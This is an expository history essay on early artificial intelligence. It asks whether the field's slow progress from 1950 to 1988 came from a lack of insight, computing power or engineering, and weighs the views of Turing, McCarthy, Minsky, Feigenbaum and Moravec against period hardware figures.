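# Rare Insight or Computing Power: What Early Artificial Intelligence Was Thought to Need

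## What was in dispute, and the machines and people of the time

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that take thought when people do them, such as proving theorems, playing chess or understanding speech. The name dates from 1955, when the mathematician John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a summer of research at Dartmouth College. The field's founders expected a great deal. By the late 1980s programs could prove textbook theorems and play strong chess, but no machine could find its way round an untidy room or follow a conversation as well as a small child.

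People disagreed about what artificial intelligence lacked. Some thought it needed insight, meaning a new idea about how to solve a problem, such as an algorithm nobody had thought of or a better way to train a machine. Others thought it needed more computing power, meaning more elementary operations per second, and that the ideas were good enough or would come easily once machines were fast. Still others thought the remaining work was mostly engineering, the slow work of building, tuning and enlarging systems on known principles, writing large programs and collecting data. Few people held any of these views in a pure form. The Dartmouth proposal, which Rodney Brooks (2018) quotes at length in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, said that computers might be too slow and too small, but that the main obstacle was programming.

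### Why the three are hard to pull apart

Suppose a program must find the right sequence of six steps, with ten options at each step. Trying all million sequences (10⁶) is called brute force. A rule of thumb that discards half the options at each step leaves 5⁶, or 15,625 sequences, which is 64 times fewer. A machine 64 times faster would do as well without the rule.

A rule that halves the options at each step reduces the search by a factor of 4,096 if the solution takes twelve steps. In general, a rule that cuts the options from b to c reduces the search by a factor of (b/c)ᵈ on a problem d steps long, so such rules gain on faster hardware as problems get longer. Unlike brute force, however, they may throw away the right answer. The Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised in the winter of 1955–56, relied on such rules. According to *Conjoined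 Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, it treated reasoning as a branching tree of possible operations and pruned the unpromising branches to keep the tree manageable.

New ideas also depend on computing power. People try an experiment once if it takes a week and a hundred times if it takes a minute, so faster machines let them try more ideas and find the good ones sooner. Because computers and ideas improved together, the history alone doesn't show which of them caused the progress. Brooks's explanation of why networks with many layers eventually succeeded includes thirty years of faster hardware, a change to how each unit responds, and a way of training the network in stages.

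Engineering overlaps with both insight and computing power. In about 1967 the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) acquired an enormous memory for its computer. Lawrence Krakauer (2011), in *Moby Memory*, recalls that it cost $380,000 and passed the simple tests, then failed when the laboratory filled it with random-looking numbers. The manufacturer's engineers eventually traced the fault to a tiny timing error. Richard Greenblatt's chess program then used the memory (as Krakauer remembers) to store positions it had already evaluated, so that it never had to work them out twice. Storing a result to avoid recomputing it is an idea, but using it here required both an expensive memory and the engineering to make that memory work. The program's improvement can't be cleanly credited to any one of the three, but evidence can bear on how much better it would have played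 if only one of them had changed.

### Rules or weights

The founders also disagreed about what kind of thing a thinking machine would be. In symbolic AI, a programmer writes down explicit symbols and rules for reasoning with them, such as symbols for Socrates and for being a man, and a rule that every man is mortal. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so nobody writes a rule for recognising a triangle. Frank Rosenblatt devised a neural network called the perceptron in the late 1950s. According to the Digital Computer Newsletter (1958), its responses began at random and became attached to kinds of things, such as squares, trees or people, as it received examples.

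Newell later described the field's history as a series of two-way choices, with neural network researchers ending up in electrical engineering departments and AI researchers in computer science. Citation counts roughly fit this account. Neural network research was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but researchers cited it much less than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the column in Communications of the ACM.

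The split between symbolic programs and neural networks bears on what early AI lacked, because the two are improved in different ways. A symbolic program that performs poorly needs more rules or better ones, which take labour or thought. With a neural network, researchers can also try making it bigger, which takes more computing power.

### The people

Alan Turing, a British mathematician, worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s and in 1950 proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in typed conversation. John McCarthy designed Lisp, the programming language used for much AI research, and founded the AI laboratory at Stanford. Marvin Minsky began with neural networks, turned to symbolic methods, and set up the AI group at MIT with McCarthy. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget, joined Minsky there,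 and the two wrote *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot do.

Newell and Simon, who wanted programs that solved problems as people do, built a third centre at what became Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Rosenblatt, a psychologist, worked outside all three centres, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Raj Reddy took a doctorate at Stanford under McCarthy, moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1969 and became known for his work on speech recognition. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who trained at Stanford in the 1970s, compared computers with the brain and concluded that the computers used in AI research had been far too weak.

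The field was small. Reddy (2005), in *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*, recalls that it had no organised way of meeting until a first international conference in 1969. Claims that good ideas were rare should take into account how few people were looking for them.

### The machines

Engineers of the period measured a computer's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. The American machines that AI researchers used stored memory in 36-bit words, each equal to four and a half modern bytes.

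The IBM 704 was the large scientific computer of the late 1950s, and Rosenblatt's group used one to simulate the perceptron. Its figures below come from *IBM 704* (1961), an entry in a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL). The PDP-6 and its successor the PDP-10, from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), became the standard machines of the AI laboratories. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1978) gives speeds and prices for each model. The laptop figures are round numbers, accurate to within a factor of a few.

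| Machine | Speed | Main memory | Price at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 (1954) | about 0.04 MIPS | up to 32,768 words (147 kilobytes) | $2.07 million, or $45,500 a month |
| PDP-6 (1964) | 0.25 MIPS | up to 262,144 words (1.2 megabytes) | $120,000, processor only |
| PDP-10, first model (1967) | 0.38 MIPS | up to 262,144 words (1.2 megabytes) | $150,000, processor only |
| PDP-10, 1975 model | 1.8 MIPS | up to about 4 million words (19 megabytes) | $250,000, processor only |
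| Ordinary laptop (2026) | about 100,000 MIPS | 16 gigabytes | about $1,000 |

The speed given for the 704 counts only additions, at 24 microseconds each, and a multiplication took ten times as long, whereas the DEC figures are averages. The DEC prices leave out the memory, disks and terminals needed to use the processor. According to *DECsystem 10*, a product report of the early 1970s, a complete system built around the 1972 model cost about $1.2 million, six times the price of its processor. Most owners also had less than the maximum memory. Krakauer recalls that MIT's PDP-6 arrived with 16,384 words, and BRL listed the 704 at Rosenblatt's own laboratory as having about 8,000.

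The basic government rental of a 704 covered 176 hours a month, so an hour cost roughly $260. In that hour the machine could do at most 150 million additions. The laptop executes that many instructions in a millisecond or two.

The 1975 PDP-10 was seven times as fast as the PDP-6 of eleven years earlier, a gain of about 20 percent a year. At that pace, computers would take about twenty-three years to become 64 times faster and match the saving from the rule of thumb above. Faster computers existed, including the supercomputers of Control Data and Cray, but they cost several times as much, and their makers designed them for long numerical calculations, with little regard for serving many people at terminals.

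AI researchers were short of computing power, and some of them helped engineer more. Four people at the Stanford laboratory did much of the groundwork for the 1975 PDP-10, and Bell and colleagues credit them by name.

Early computers lacked good ways to take in images as well as arithmetic power. To get a picture into a computer in the early 1960s, researchers had to photograph the subject on film, make a print, wrap it round a drum and turn the drum past a single light sensor. Brooks argues that this is why early AI concentrated on games, logic and algebra, where a keyboard and a printer were enough. Turing had reasoned the same way in 1948. The difficulty fits none of the three answers neatly, though engineering is the nearest. Because of it, the early record comes mostly from problems that researchers picked because they could be entered into a computer of the day.

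### Sharing them

In the 1950s most programmers never touched the computer. They handed in a deck of punched cards, an operator ran it along with everyone else's, and the printout came back hours later, often showing only a small error such as a missing comma. McCarthy wanted each user to be able to behave as though in sole control of a machine, and called this time-sharing. *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (McCarthy, 1983) dates the idea to about 1955. In a memo to MIT, *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709*, McCarthy (1959) estimated that time-sharing would cut the time needed to get a problem solved about fivefold, but admitted that any figure was a guess.

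Fernando Corbató and two colleagues at MIT's Computer Center demonstrated a working time-sharing system in November 1961. By 1963 it was a stable, large-scale service, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011), and it let 32 users work as if each had a computer to themselves. DEC then designed the PDP-6 for time-sharing from the start, with advice from McCarthy and Minsky. Its first operating system ran the active programs in turn for half a second each.

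Time-sharing did not make any single program faster. When ten people had programs running on a PDP-6, each got 0.025 MIPS, less than one person had alone on a 704. The loss was smaller in practice, because someone who is typing or thinking uses almost no machine time. Still, time-sharing gave up computing power to save people's time, which was an obviously good trade to anyone who thought that AI was short of ideas and of programs to test them.

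### From 1950 to 1988

- 1950: Turing publishes *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.
- 1956: The Dartmouth summer project meets. Newell and Simon arrive with the Logic Theorist.
- 1957–58: Rosenblatt develops the theory of the perceptron and simulates it on an IBM 704.
- 1959: The MIT group begins work, by the account of Chiou, Music and colleagues, in *A Marriage of Convenience*. In 1963 it joins Project MAC, which brings together MIT's research on computing.
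- 1964: DEC delivers the first PDP-6.
- 1969: Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons*.
- Early 1970s: Broken promises make government and military funders reluctant to go on paying for some of the best-known projects.
- 1980: The new American Association for Artificial Intelligence holds its first conference. Reddy was surprised, looking back, at how few of the papers dealt with learning, speech or robotics.
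- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, a method that trains every layer of a neural network by working out how much each weight contributed to the error. In a perceptron, typically only the last layer learned.
- 1988: Moravec publishes *Mind Children*, which sets out the comparison with the brain. Minsky and Papert reissue *Perceptrons* with a new epilogue.

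### What different evidence can show

Proposals and papers from the time show what people believed and when, but not whether they were right. Memoirs need even more care, since the people who write the history of a field are usually the ones whose approach prevailed. Forecasts are useful because they can fail. A failed forecast shows that the forecaster left something out, though it seldom shows what.

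Calculations of the computing power that intelligence needs can show how far short the machines fell, but only if one accepts their premise, which is usually that a computer must do about as much work as a brain. They set no limit on how much computation a cleverer method might save. A theorem's conclusion is certain, but a proof about one kind of network holds only for that kind, and someone has to check whether it covers the larger networks that people cared about. Records of the perceptron machines show what small networks did with real inputs, but not what a network a thousand times the size would have done.

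Contests between rival methods, as in chess and speech recognition, at least hold the task fixed, but the winning team often had a faster computer as well as a better program. Rerunning programs on different computers comes closest to a proper experiment. Running a modern program on an old computer shows the gain due to ideas, and running an old program on a modern computer shows the gain due to speed. Hindsight still affects the result, because the modern programmer knows which ideas work and may have learned this on fast machines.

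For the years since 2012, researchers have directly measured how much compute (the total number of operations) developers use to train a system, and how much less compute the same result requires each year. The second quantity, called algorithmic progress, is the closest available measure of insight. But it comes from a period when neural networks already worked, so applying its proportions to 1965 is a guess.

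## What the founders said was missing

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing guessed that the missing program, one that would let a computer hold its own in typed conversation, would take about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. He started from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits. He preferred the low end and supposed that most of the space was used for visual memories. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ digits.

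Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, or some fifty instructions for the Manchester computer he was using. At that rate, one person would take a million days to write 10⁹ digits. He concluded that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do it, if they threw nothing away. Each of them would have to work about 333 days a year, so with weekends and holidays about eighty people would be needed.

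A large organisation could have managed the amount of engineering Turing described. The manager in charge of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers, later estimated that IBM spent about 5,000 person-years on it in the 1960s. But Turing's calculation holds only if sixty people each know which thousand digits to write every day, and nobody knew what they should write.

Turing wanted a quicker way to build a thinking machine, so he proposed programming the mind of a child and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. The program could then be short, and teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a person. The teacher would use rewards, punishments and plain instructions, and would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. Turing had tried this on a small scale,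 but admitted that his teaching had been too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing worried less about computing power. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 digits, and he expected engineers to manage the roughly 6,000-fold increase in memory that was needed. He thought speed was probably sufficient already, because the parts of an electronic computer worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. This is the weakest step in his argument, because billions of nerve cells work at once, while the computers of 1950 did one thing at a time, and a factor of a thousand makes up little of the difference. AI laboratories were also slow to get the memory. The largest PDP-10 of 1975 could hold about 150 million digits in its main memory, a seventh of what Turing had asked for.

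### The summer at Dartmouth

In August 1955 four people asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten researchers to spend two months at Dartmouth. They were McCarthy and Minsky, both in their twenties; Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information; and Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) named "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have" as the major obstacle, ahead of any shortage of speed or memory.

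The founders' other headings suggest that their inability to write programs came from a shortage of ideas about what to program, rather than a shortage of programmers' time. They guessed that much of thinking consists of manipulating words by rules, but conceded that nobody had stated this precisely or worked out an example. They conjectured that creative thinking is competent thinking with some randomness added, and called the conjecture clearly incomplete. They ruled out solving problems by trying every possible answer in order, because it is inefficient, and observed that no theory yet existed for measuring a method's efficiency. They thought that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer.

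Some twenty-five years later, Minsky recalled that Rochester had arrived that summer with a cubic foot of printout from a simulated neural network of several hundred units. Rochester had run it on the 701 for a long time to see whether it would organise itself, and told Minsky that he couldn't see anything happening. A faster computer would have produced more output without solving that problem.

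The other memory was of a proof that Minsky found without a computer. He was trying to work out how a program might prove theorems in geometry, and he worked through the program's steps on paper. The theorem was that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. He gave the imaginary program a general hint that two angles are equal if they are in matching places in two congruent triangles. Take a triangle ABC in which AB equals BC. The angle at A lies in triangle BAC, and the angle at C lies in triangle BCA. The program would compare the sides in order and find that BA equals BC, AC equals CA and CB equals AB, so the triangles are congruent and the angles are equal. They are the same triangle with its corners named in a different order, and a person would probably not think of comparing it with itself. Minsky nearly jumped out of his chair, not knowing that the ancient Greek geometer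 Pappus had found the same proof.

Minsky had the idea in a few hours. Herbert Gelernter of IBM then built a program based on it, which required a new programming language, and had it working in 1959. But neither Minsky nor his imaginary program could prove the next theorem he tried, about the lines that bisect a triangle's angles.

### McCarthy's strokes of genius

McCarthy made the strongest case that the field lacked insight. In December 1972 he drafted notes to justify continued support for AI, and for his own Stanford laboratory in particular, from ARPA (later DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency. He thought it clear that "some major stroke of genius is required", and possibly more than one. After that, human-level intelligence might take only a few years, or need many further discoveries, each building on the last. He thought the most anyone could say was that it would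 take between five and five hundred years.

His reason was that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. Computers did much better than humans at tasks that needed only mechanisms people already understood. Such mechanisms worked up to a point for chess and theorem-proving. The work of AI was to find the other mechanisms and program them. He wrote that proper research computers had come with ARPA funding, and that Stanford and MIT had suitable ones by 1967. The best machine of that kind that year ran at about 0.4 MIPS.

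In another memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (May 1973), McCarthy set out to describe the science apart from the question of who should pay for it. He thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He judged the task about as hard as writing the DNA for an artificial animal that would have specified properties and breed true. He was more open to a schedule for computer vision in factories, cars and weapons, which he thought engineers could probably develop from existing knowledge.

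An estimate as wide as five to five hundred years is roughly what one should give for a single unpredictable discovery. Suppose the discovery has the same chance of arriving in any year, and the average wait is a century. Then there is a 90% chance that it arrives between about 5 and 300 years from now. The range stays the same for as long as the discovery fails to arrive, because a year of waiting brings it no nearer, whereas a year of engineering reduces the work remaining. McCarthy answered like someone waiting for a discovery. In *AI* (1987), his written answers to an interviewer's questions from January of that year, he again gave five to five hundred years, and added that some of the conceptual problems had not even been formulated.

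McCarthy thought the discovery should come from the epistemological part of AI, which deals with the facts a program needs and what follows from them. He distinguished this from the heuristic part, which deals with finding an answer among many possibilities in a reasonable time, and blamed slow progress on his colleagues' neglect of the epistemological part. *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft article for Collier's Encyclopedia (McCarthy 1978), gives the example of a program for planning trips. The program has to represent the fact that travel agents know airline schedules, even though it doesn't have the schedules itself. If nobody can find a way to write down facts about what other people know, the program won't work out that it should ask a travel agent, however fast the computer is.

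McCarthy thought a program needed some initial knowledge before it could understand what it read, and nobody had managed to supply that in a general enough form. Vocabulary was no obstacle, since anyone could read a whole dictionary into a computer. The lack of initial knowledge was also, in effect, his explanation of why Turing's child machine had not developed adult intelligence. To change what an existing program did, a programmer had to understand it thoroughly and alter it in several places, which McCarthy compared to carrying out all education by brain surgery.

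McCarthy's best example of a missing idea comes from chess. In the 1950s a chess master wrote a program that considered the seven most plausible moves, seven replies to each, and so on to a depth of four, which gives 7⁴, or 2,401, final positions. A program can skip most of them. Once it has found one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already examined, it can drop that move without looking at the remaining replies. If it happens to examine the moves in the best order, it needs only 97 positions. Every human player reasons this way, but the chess master had not noticed himself doing it. McCarthy suspected that programs still lacked other features of human thought that would seem just as obvious once someone pointed them out.

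In this example, a computer 25 times as fast would have made up for the missing idea at that depth, though not at greater ones. The example still shows how McCarthy could believe that AI needed genius without expecting the answer to be complicated.

### One Einstein, or 1.7

McCarthy's best-known remark on the subject exists in at least two forms. In one, he told the journalist George Johnson, in *Machinery of the Mind* (1984), that brilliance might solve AI, "so that all we lack is one Einstein." People who quote the line usually leave out his next point, that AI was more likely at the beginning of a long, slow progression, like genetics, and could take just as long to understand fully.

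The other form is a recipe in which artificial intelligence needs 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects. Reddy (1988) credited it to McCarthy in *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. This seems to be the earliest printed version. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1978 but cites no source. She presents it as a resigned admission near the end of McCarthy's research career. That can't be right, because he had said much the same thing in 1972 and was still doing research in 1987, on a form of reasoning in which a program draws conclusions from the absence of information.

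McCarthy meant the recipe, including its decimals, as a joke, but the ingredients are interesting. Michael Faraday was an experimenter with little mathematics, and James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's findings on electricity and magnetism into equations, so the recipe includes far more experiment than a request for one Einstein would. It also includes a great deal of engineering, but no faster computers. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, and three-tenths of that is around $3 billion at 1981 prices. MIT's AI laboratory was spending about $2.5 million a year in 1981, so that sum would have funded it for some twelve hundred years.

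McCarthy repeatedly and seriously compared AI with genetics. In 1987 he said a hundred years had passed between Mendel and the genetic code, which is almost exactly right. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and scientists finished working out the code in 1966. But that progress took more than insight. Almost everyone ignored Mendel's paper until 1900. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA from X-ray photographs, and physicists discovered how crystals scatter X-rays only in 1912, so even an Einstein could not have found the double helix in 1870. Chemists worked out the code by making artificial strands of RNA and seeing what protein each produced. If genetics is the right model for AI, it supports the view that the field needed better instruments at least as much as it supports McCarthy's.

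### Minsky's many parts

Minsky did not think one great idea would be enough. By 1981 he and Papert were working on what they called the society of the mind, the conjecture that intelligence comes from many small systems, each able to do one kind of thing and none of them intelligent. He said he wanted an "administrative theory" rather than a unified theory of the kind physicists have. It would explain how a mind can have enough parts, and know enough about each of them, to solve the problems it meets.

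This makes the search for an Einstein look misguided. Minsky made the same point about genius in general in his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, where he argued that people who marvel at great composers and scientists should first explain how ordinary people do ordinary things. He suspected that genius and ordinary thinking were not very different. He was impressed when a program could do something a child can do that drew on several kinds of knowledge at once. He thought calculus was a fundamentally easy kind of expertise, and one of his students had written a program for it by 1961.

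Minsky's recollections are mixed on whether hardware was ever the limit. In the early 1950s he thought it was. Computers then had about a thousand words of memory, which he considered too little for any interesting learning. After building a small network machine, he decided that a useful one might need thousands or millions of artificial nerve cells, which he couldn't afford. By the 1970s he no longer described hardware as the limit. The AI group had received about a million dollars a year from ARPA since around 1963, and had spent the first years' money on hardware and students. By the tenth year it had what Minsky described as the most powerful computer system of its kind in the world, and nearly all the money went on people.

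In 1963 Minsky's student Thomas Evans finished a program that solved puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" It did about as well as an intelligent high-school student. It also used nearly all of a memory of about a million bits, when memory cost around a dollar a bit. By 1981 the same amount cost about a hundred dollars. Evans couldn't have made his program much bigger, whatever ideas he had. Minsky concluded that what people call intuition breaks down into many ordinary steps when examined closely, and that finding the steps is the hard part.

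### Feigenbaum's answer: knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who worked near McCarthy but did not always agree with him, thought AI lacked knowledge. He meant the particular facts and rules of thumb that a specialist picks up over years of practice. In a 1977 conference paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it contains, and only secondarily from the generality or power of its reasoning.

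Feigenbaum's evidence was a set of working programs. DENDRAL, which he began in the 1960s with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, worked out the structure of an organic compound from the masses of the fragments it breaks into. A modest chemical formula can allow millions of structures, and the chemists' knowledge of how molecules break let the program discard nearly all of them. MYCIN, a later Stanford program, helped doctors diagnose bacterial infections of the blood. Its reasoning procedure was fairly simple. When the group replaced the medical rules with rules about lung disease, the same procedure produced a useful program for that field. This was a fair but limited test of his claim.

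If he was right, the remaining work was engineering, and AI needed neither a genius nor a faster computer. According to Johnson, Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the job of interviewing doctors, lawyers or geologists and turning what they know into rules. This resembles the work of Turing's sixty programmers, except that the programmers could now ask experts what to write.

Feigenbaum also had a theory of why his colleagues had missed this. In a passage that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes from his 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he describes the first generation of researchers as young people with an explicit faith that finding the essence of great chess would mean finding the core of human thought. He complains that it hadn't occurred to them to notice all the brilliant chess players who are unexceptional at everything else.

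McCarthy objected that each of these expert programs had a very narrow domain. MYCIN had rules about bacteria but lacked a child's understanding of what a person is. In 1978 he wrote that all the programs of the day lacked any general view of the world and of actions and events, and that without a breakthrough there, human-level intelligence outside narrow domains was far off. He didn't dispute that the programs were useful. In 1987 he named decisions that draw on many facts in a fairly shallow way, such as whether to allow a credit card charge, as the best commercial prospect in AI. Feigenbaum thought the programs would get steadily more capable as people added rules, but McCarthy thought they would grow larger and stay narrow.

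### How far to trust them

Most of these people needed money when they gave their opinions. The Dartmouth proposal asked a charitable foundation to support ten people for a summer, and it suited that request to say that computers were adequate and good minds were scarce. McCarthy wrote his 1972 notes to keep DARPA's funding, and his warning that the goal might be five centuries away was quite a good argument for the long-term research without deadlines that he wanted. But the need for money is a weak explanation for his view, because he gave the same diagnosis in a 1973 memo that set aside the question of support, and again to interviewers in 1984 and 1987.

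Feigenbaum's interest was more direct. In 1980 and 1981 he and his colleagues founded two companies to sell expert systems and the training to build them, and Johnson quotes him saying that investors who had been looking at biotechnology were now looking at AI. This doesn't make him wrong, and he had been building such programs for some fifteen years before there was a market for them, but his claims of the 1980s deserve less weight than his papers of the 1970s. His 1983 book warned Americans about a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that, a quarter of a century earlier, leading American researchers had described the same ambitions as nearly achieved.

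Hardly anyone in the field was a disinterested party, because more than half the money for university computing research came from DARPA. Even Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982) acknowledges DARPA's sponsorship on its title page.

The founders also changed their minds, and didn't always remember doing so. In 1967 Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest science had ever undertaken (American Heritage, 2001). McCarthy told Johnson that progress had been slower than he'd hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". Moravec reported that McCarthy had founded the Stanford laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. A goal isn't quite an expectation, so both accounts could be true, but it is hard to believe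 that McCarthy would have said five hundred years in 1963. He seems to have started insisting on the need for genius because he was disappointed. That counts in favour of his view, since he had already tried simply getting on with the work.

The people who said that computers were good enough went to a lot of trouble to get better ones. MIT bought its enormous memory, researchers at Stanford helped design the 1975 PDP-10, and in 1973 a group at MIT began designing a computer specially for Lisp, because large Lisp programs ran annoyingly slowly on shared machines. Spending on this scale suggests that a lack of computing power held these researchers back more than their diagnoses allowed for, even if they didn't expect faster computers to supply the missing idea.

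The founders tended to find that the field lacked whatever they were working on. McCarthy, who used mathematical logic to represent facts, thought it lacked a good way to represent facts. Feigenbaum, who built programs out of expert knowledge, thought it lacked expert knowledge. Minsky thought it lacked an account of how many small mechanisms work together, which was the theory he was writing. Perhaps each chose his research because he had seen what was needed, but it is at least as likely that years of work on one part of a problem make that part look like the whole. They broadly agreed that a shortage of computing power was not the main trouble, and this should carry more weight than any of their particular answers because it was outside their own specialties. Even on this point their views weren't independent, since McCarthy and Minsky wrote the Dartmouth proposal together, founded the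 MIT group together and trained many of the people who came after them.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He and Moravec had long disagreed about this. The speed of the machines available to McCarthy rose about 45-fold between the IBM 704 and the PDP-10 of 1975, but he was as stuck at the end as at the beginning. His experience is real evidence that somewhat faster computers didn't help, but we can't know from it what he would have tried, or what would have worked, on a machine a million times faster, which nobody had in the 1970s.

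## Calculating how much computing power intelligence needs

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford, trying to make a computer steer a small vehicle using pictures from a television camera. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's PDP-10 soon proved far too slow for even this simple kind of vision. McCarthy, his adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough, so Moravec tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), an essay dated 12 May 1976, he concluded that it would have to be about a million times faster than the computers AI laboratories had.

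### From the eye to the computer

Moravec began with sight because biologists understood the first few layers of nerve cells behind the eye fairly well. Cells in the retina perform simple operations on every point of an image, such as picking out edges or subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding area so that fine detail stands out. Vision programs performed the same operations, so he could use them to estimate how much computer time it would take to do the work of a given amount of nerve tissue. The calculation has five steps.

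1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what passes along it as an image of a million points, or pixels.
2. The part of the brain that handles sight is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one simple operation. If all of it works as hard as the retina, each image goes through a thousand operations.
3. The eye handles about ten images a second, so human vision performs 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second.
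4. Even with a carefully written program, a PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds for one such operation on an image of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million. A full-size image would take 160 seconds.
5. To keep up with human vision, a PDP-10 would therefore have to be 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast.

Moravec then allowed that a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he cut his estimate by a little more than a factor of ten. This left human vision equal to about 100,000 PDP-10s running programs written in the machine's own instructions. Programs in Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

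The fourth step is sound. At the speed DEC gave for the first PDP-10, a program could run about 60 million instructions in 160 seconds, or 60 for each pixel, which is reasonable for subtracting a local average. The second step is a guess. Nobody knew what the deeper layers did, and they might do something much harder than finding edges, or something that a program could do with much less computation.

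Moravec checked the result with a second estimate that didn't involve sight. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second, which makes 40 × 10¹² yes-or-no choices a second. A PDP-10 instruction specifies one of 32 operations, one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 places in memory, which amounts to 5 + 4 + 18, or 27, yes-or-no choices. Assuming a million instructions a second and correcting for the many sequences of instructions that have the same effect, he got about 10 million choices a second for the computer. The brain's rate is 4 million times higher, a ratio he called about a million.

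This check is weaker than it seems, because it compares the brain's parts with the computer's instructions. Moravec noted that a PDP-10 contained something like 100,000 switching devices, each able to change ten million times a second, which gives 10¹² choices a second. If we count parts on both sides, the brain was only 40 times ahead. He explained, correctly, that a general-purpose computer gives up most of its raw capacity to be easy to reprogram, but this means that much of the millionfold gap came from how engineers had arranged the parts.

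### Enough power to fly

Moravec compared AI with the invention of the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. He argued that flight was extremely difficult with a weak engine, but that "with enough power anything will fly," even a shingle. He thought engineers learned the finer points of aerodynamics most easily after they had some bad aeroplanes to study.

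The history of flight supports him less than he thought. He cited Samuel Langley as an example of too little power, but Langley's steam-driven models flew in 1896. Langley's full-size aeroplane of 1903 had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and it fell into the Potomac twice. The Wrights flew nine days after the second crash. They succeeded because they had worked out how to control an aeroplane in the air and had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

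His boldest claim was that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that they were impractical only because machines were slow. He argued that researchers therefore had to spend their time looking for methods that needed less computing power, even where there was no evidence that any existed. More modestly, he claimed that with more power they could try out competing schemes and see which worked. He accused influential people in the field of snobbery, saying they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover, and looked down on the idea that its problems were ones of scale and complexity that could be solved through steady improvement and occasional insights. He also thought that researchers had stopped talking about the shortage of computing power partly because they feared losing their funding.

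Moravec's best argument against the need for genius was that if intelligence has evolved several times, it probably doesn't depend on one very lucky step. Octopuses evolved their large brains independently of ours. In one film he described, an octopus saw a lobster inside a corked fishbowl, went back and forth to its lair for a long while, then took hold of the bowl, pulled out the cork and ate the lobster. Crows and apes also evolved their abilities separately. But evolution had a great many tries, which Moravec later put at no more than about 10¹⁸ lives. A step that evolution found several times could still be hard to find for a laboratory that can try only a few ideas a week.

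### McCarthy's slow demonstration

McCarthy replied within about two weeks, in notes titled *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from a file dated 29 May. He doubted Moravec's conclusion. He thought that the computers of the time, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would be enough even on a machine a billion times as powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

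McCarthy called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's own numbers against it. If seeing a picture takes a thousand operations, and each takes 160 seconds, then a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The new PDP-10 would take 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. So if vision lacked only speed, the new machine could interpret a photograph overnight.

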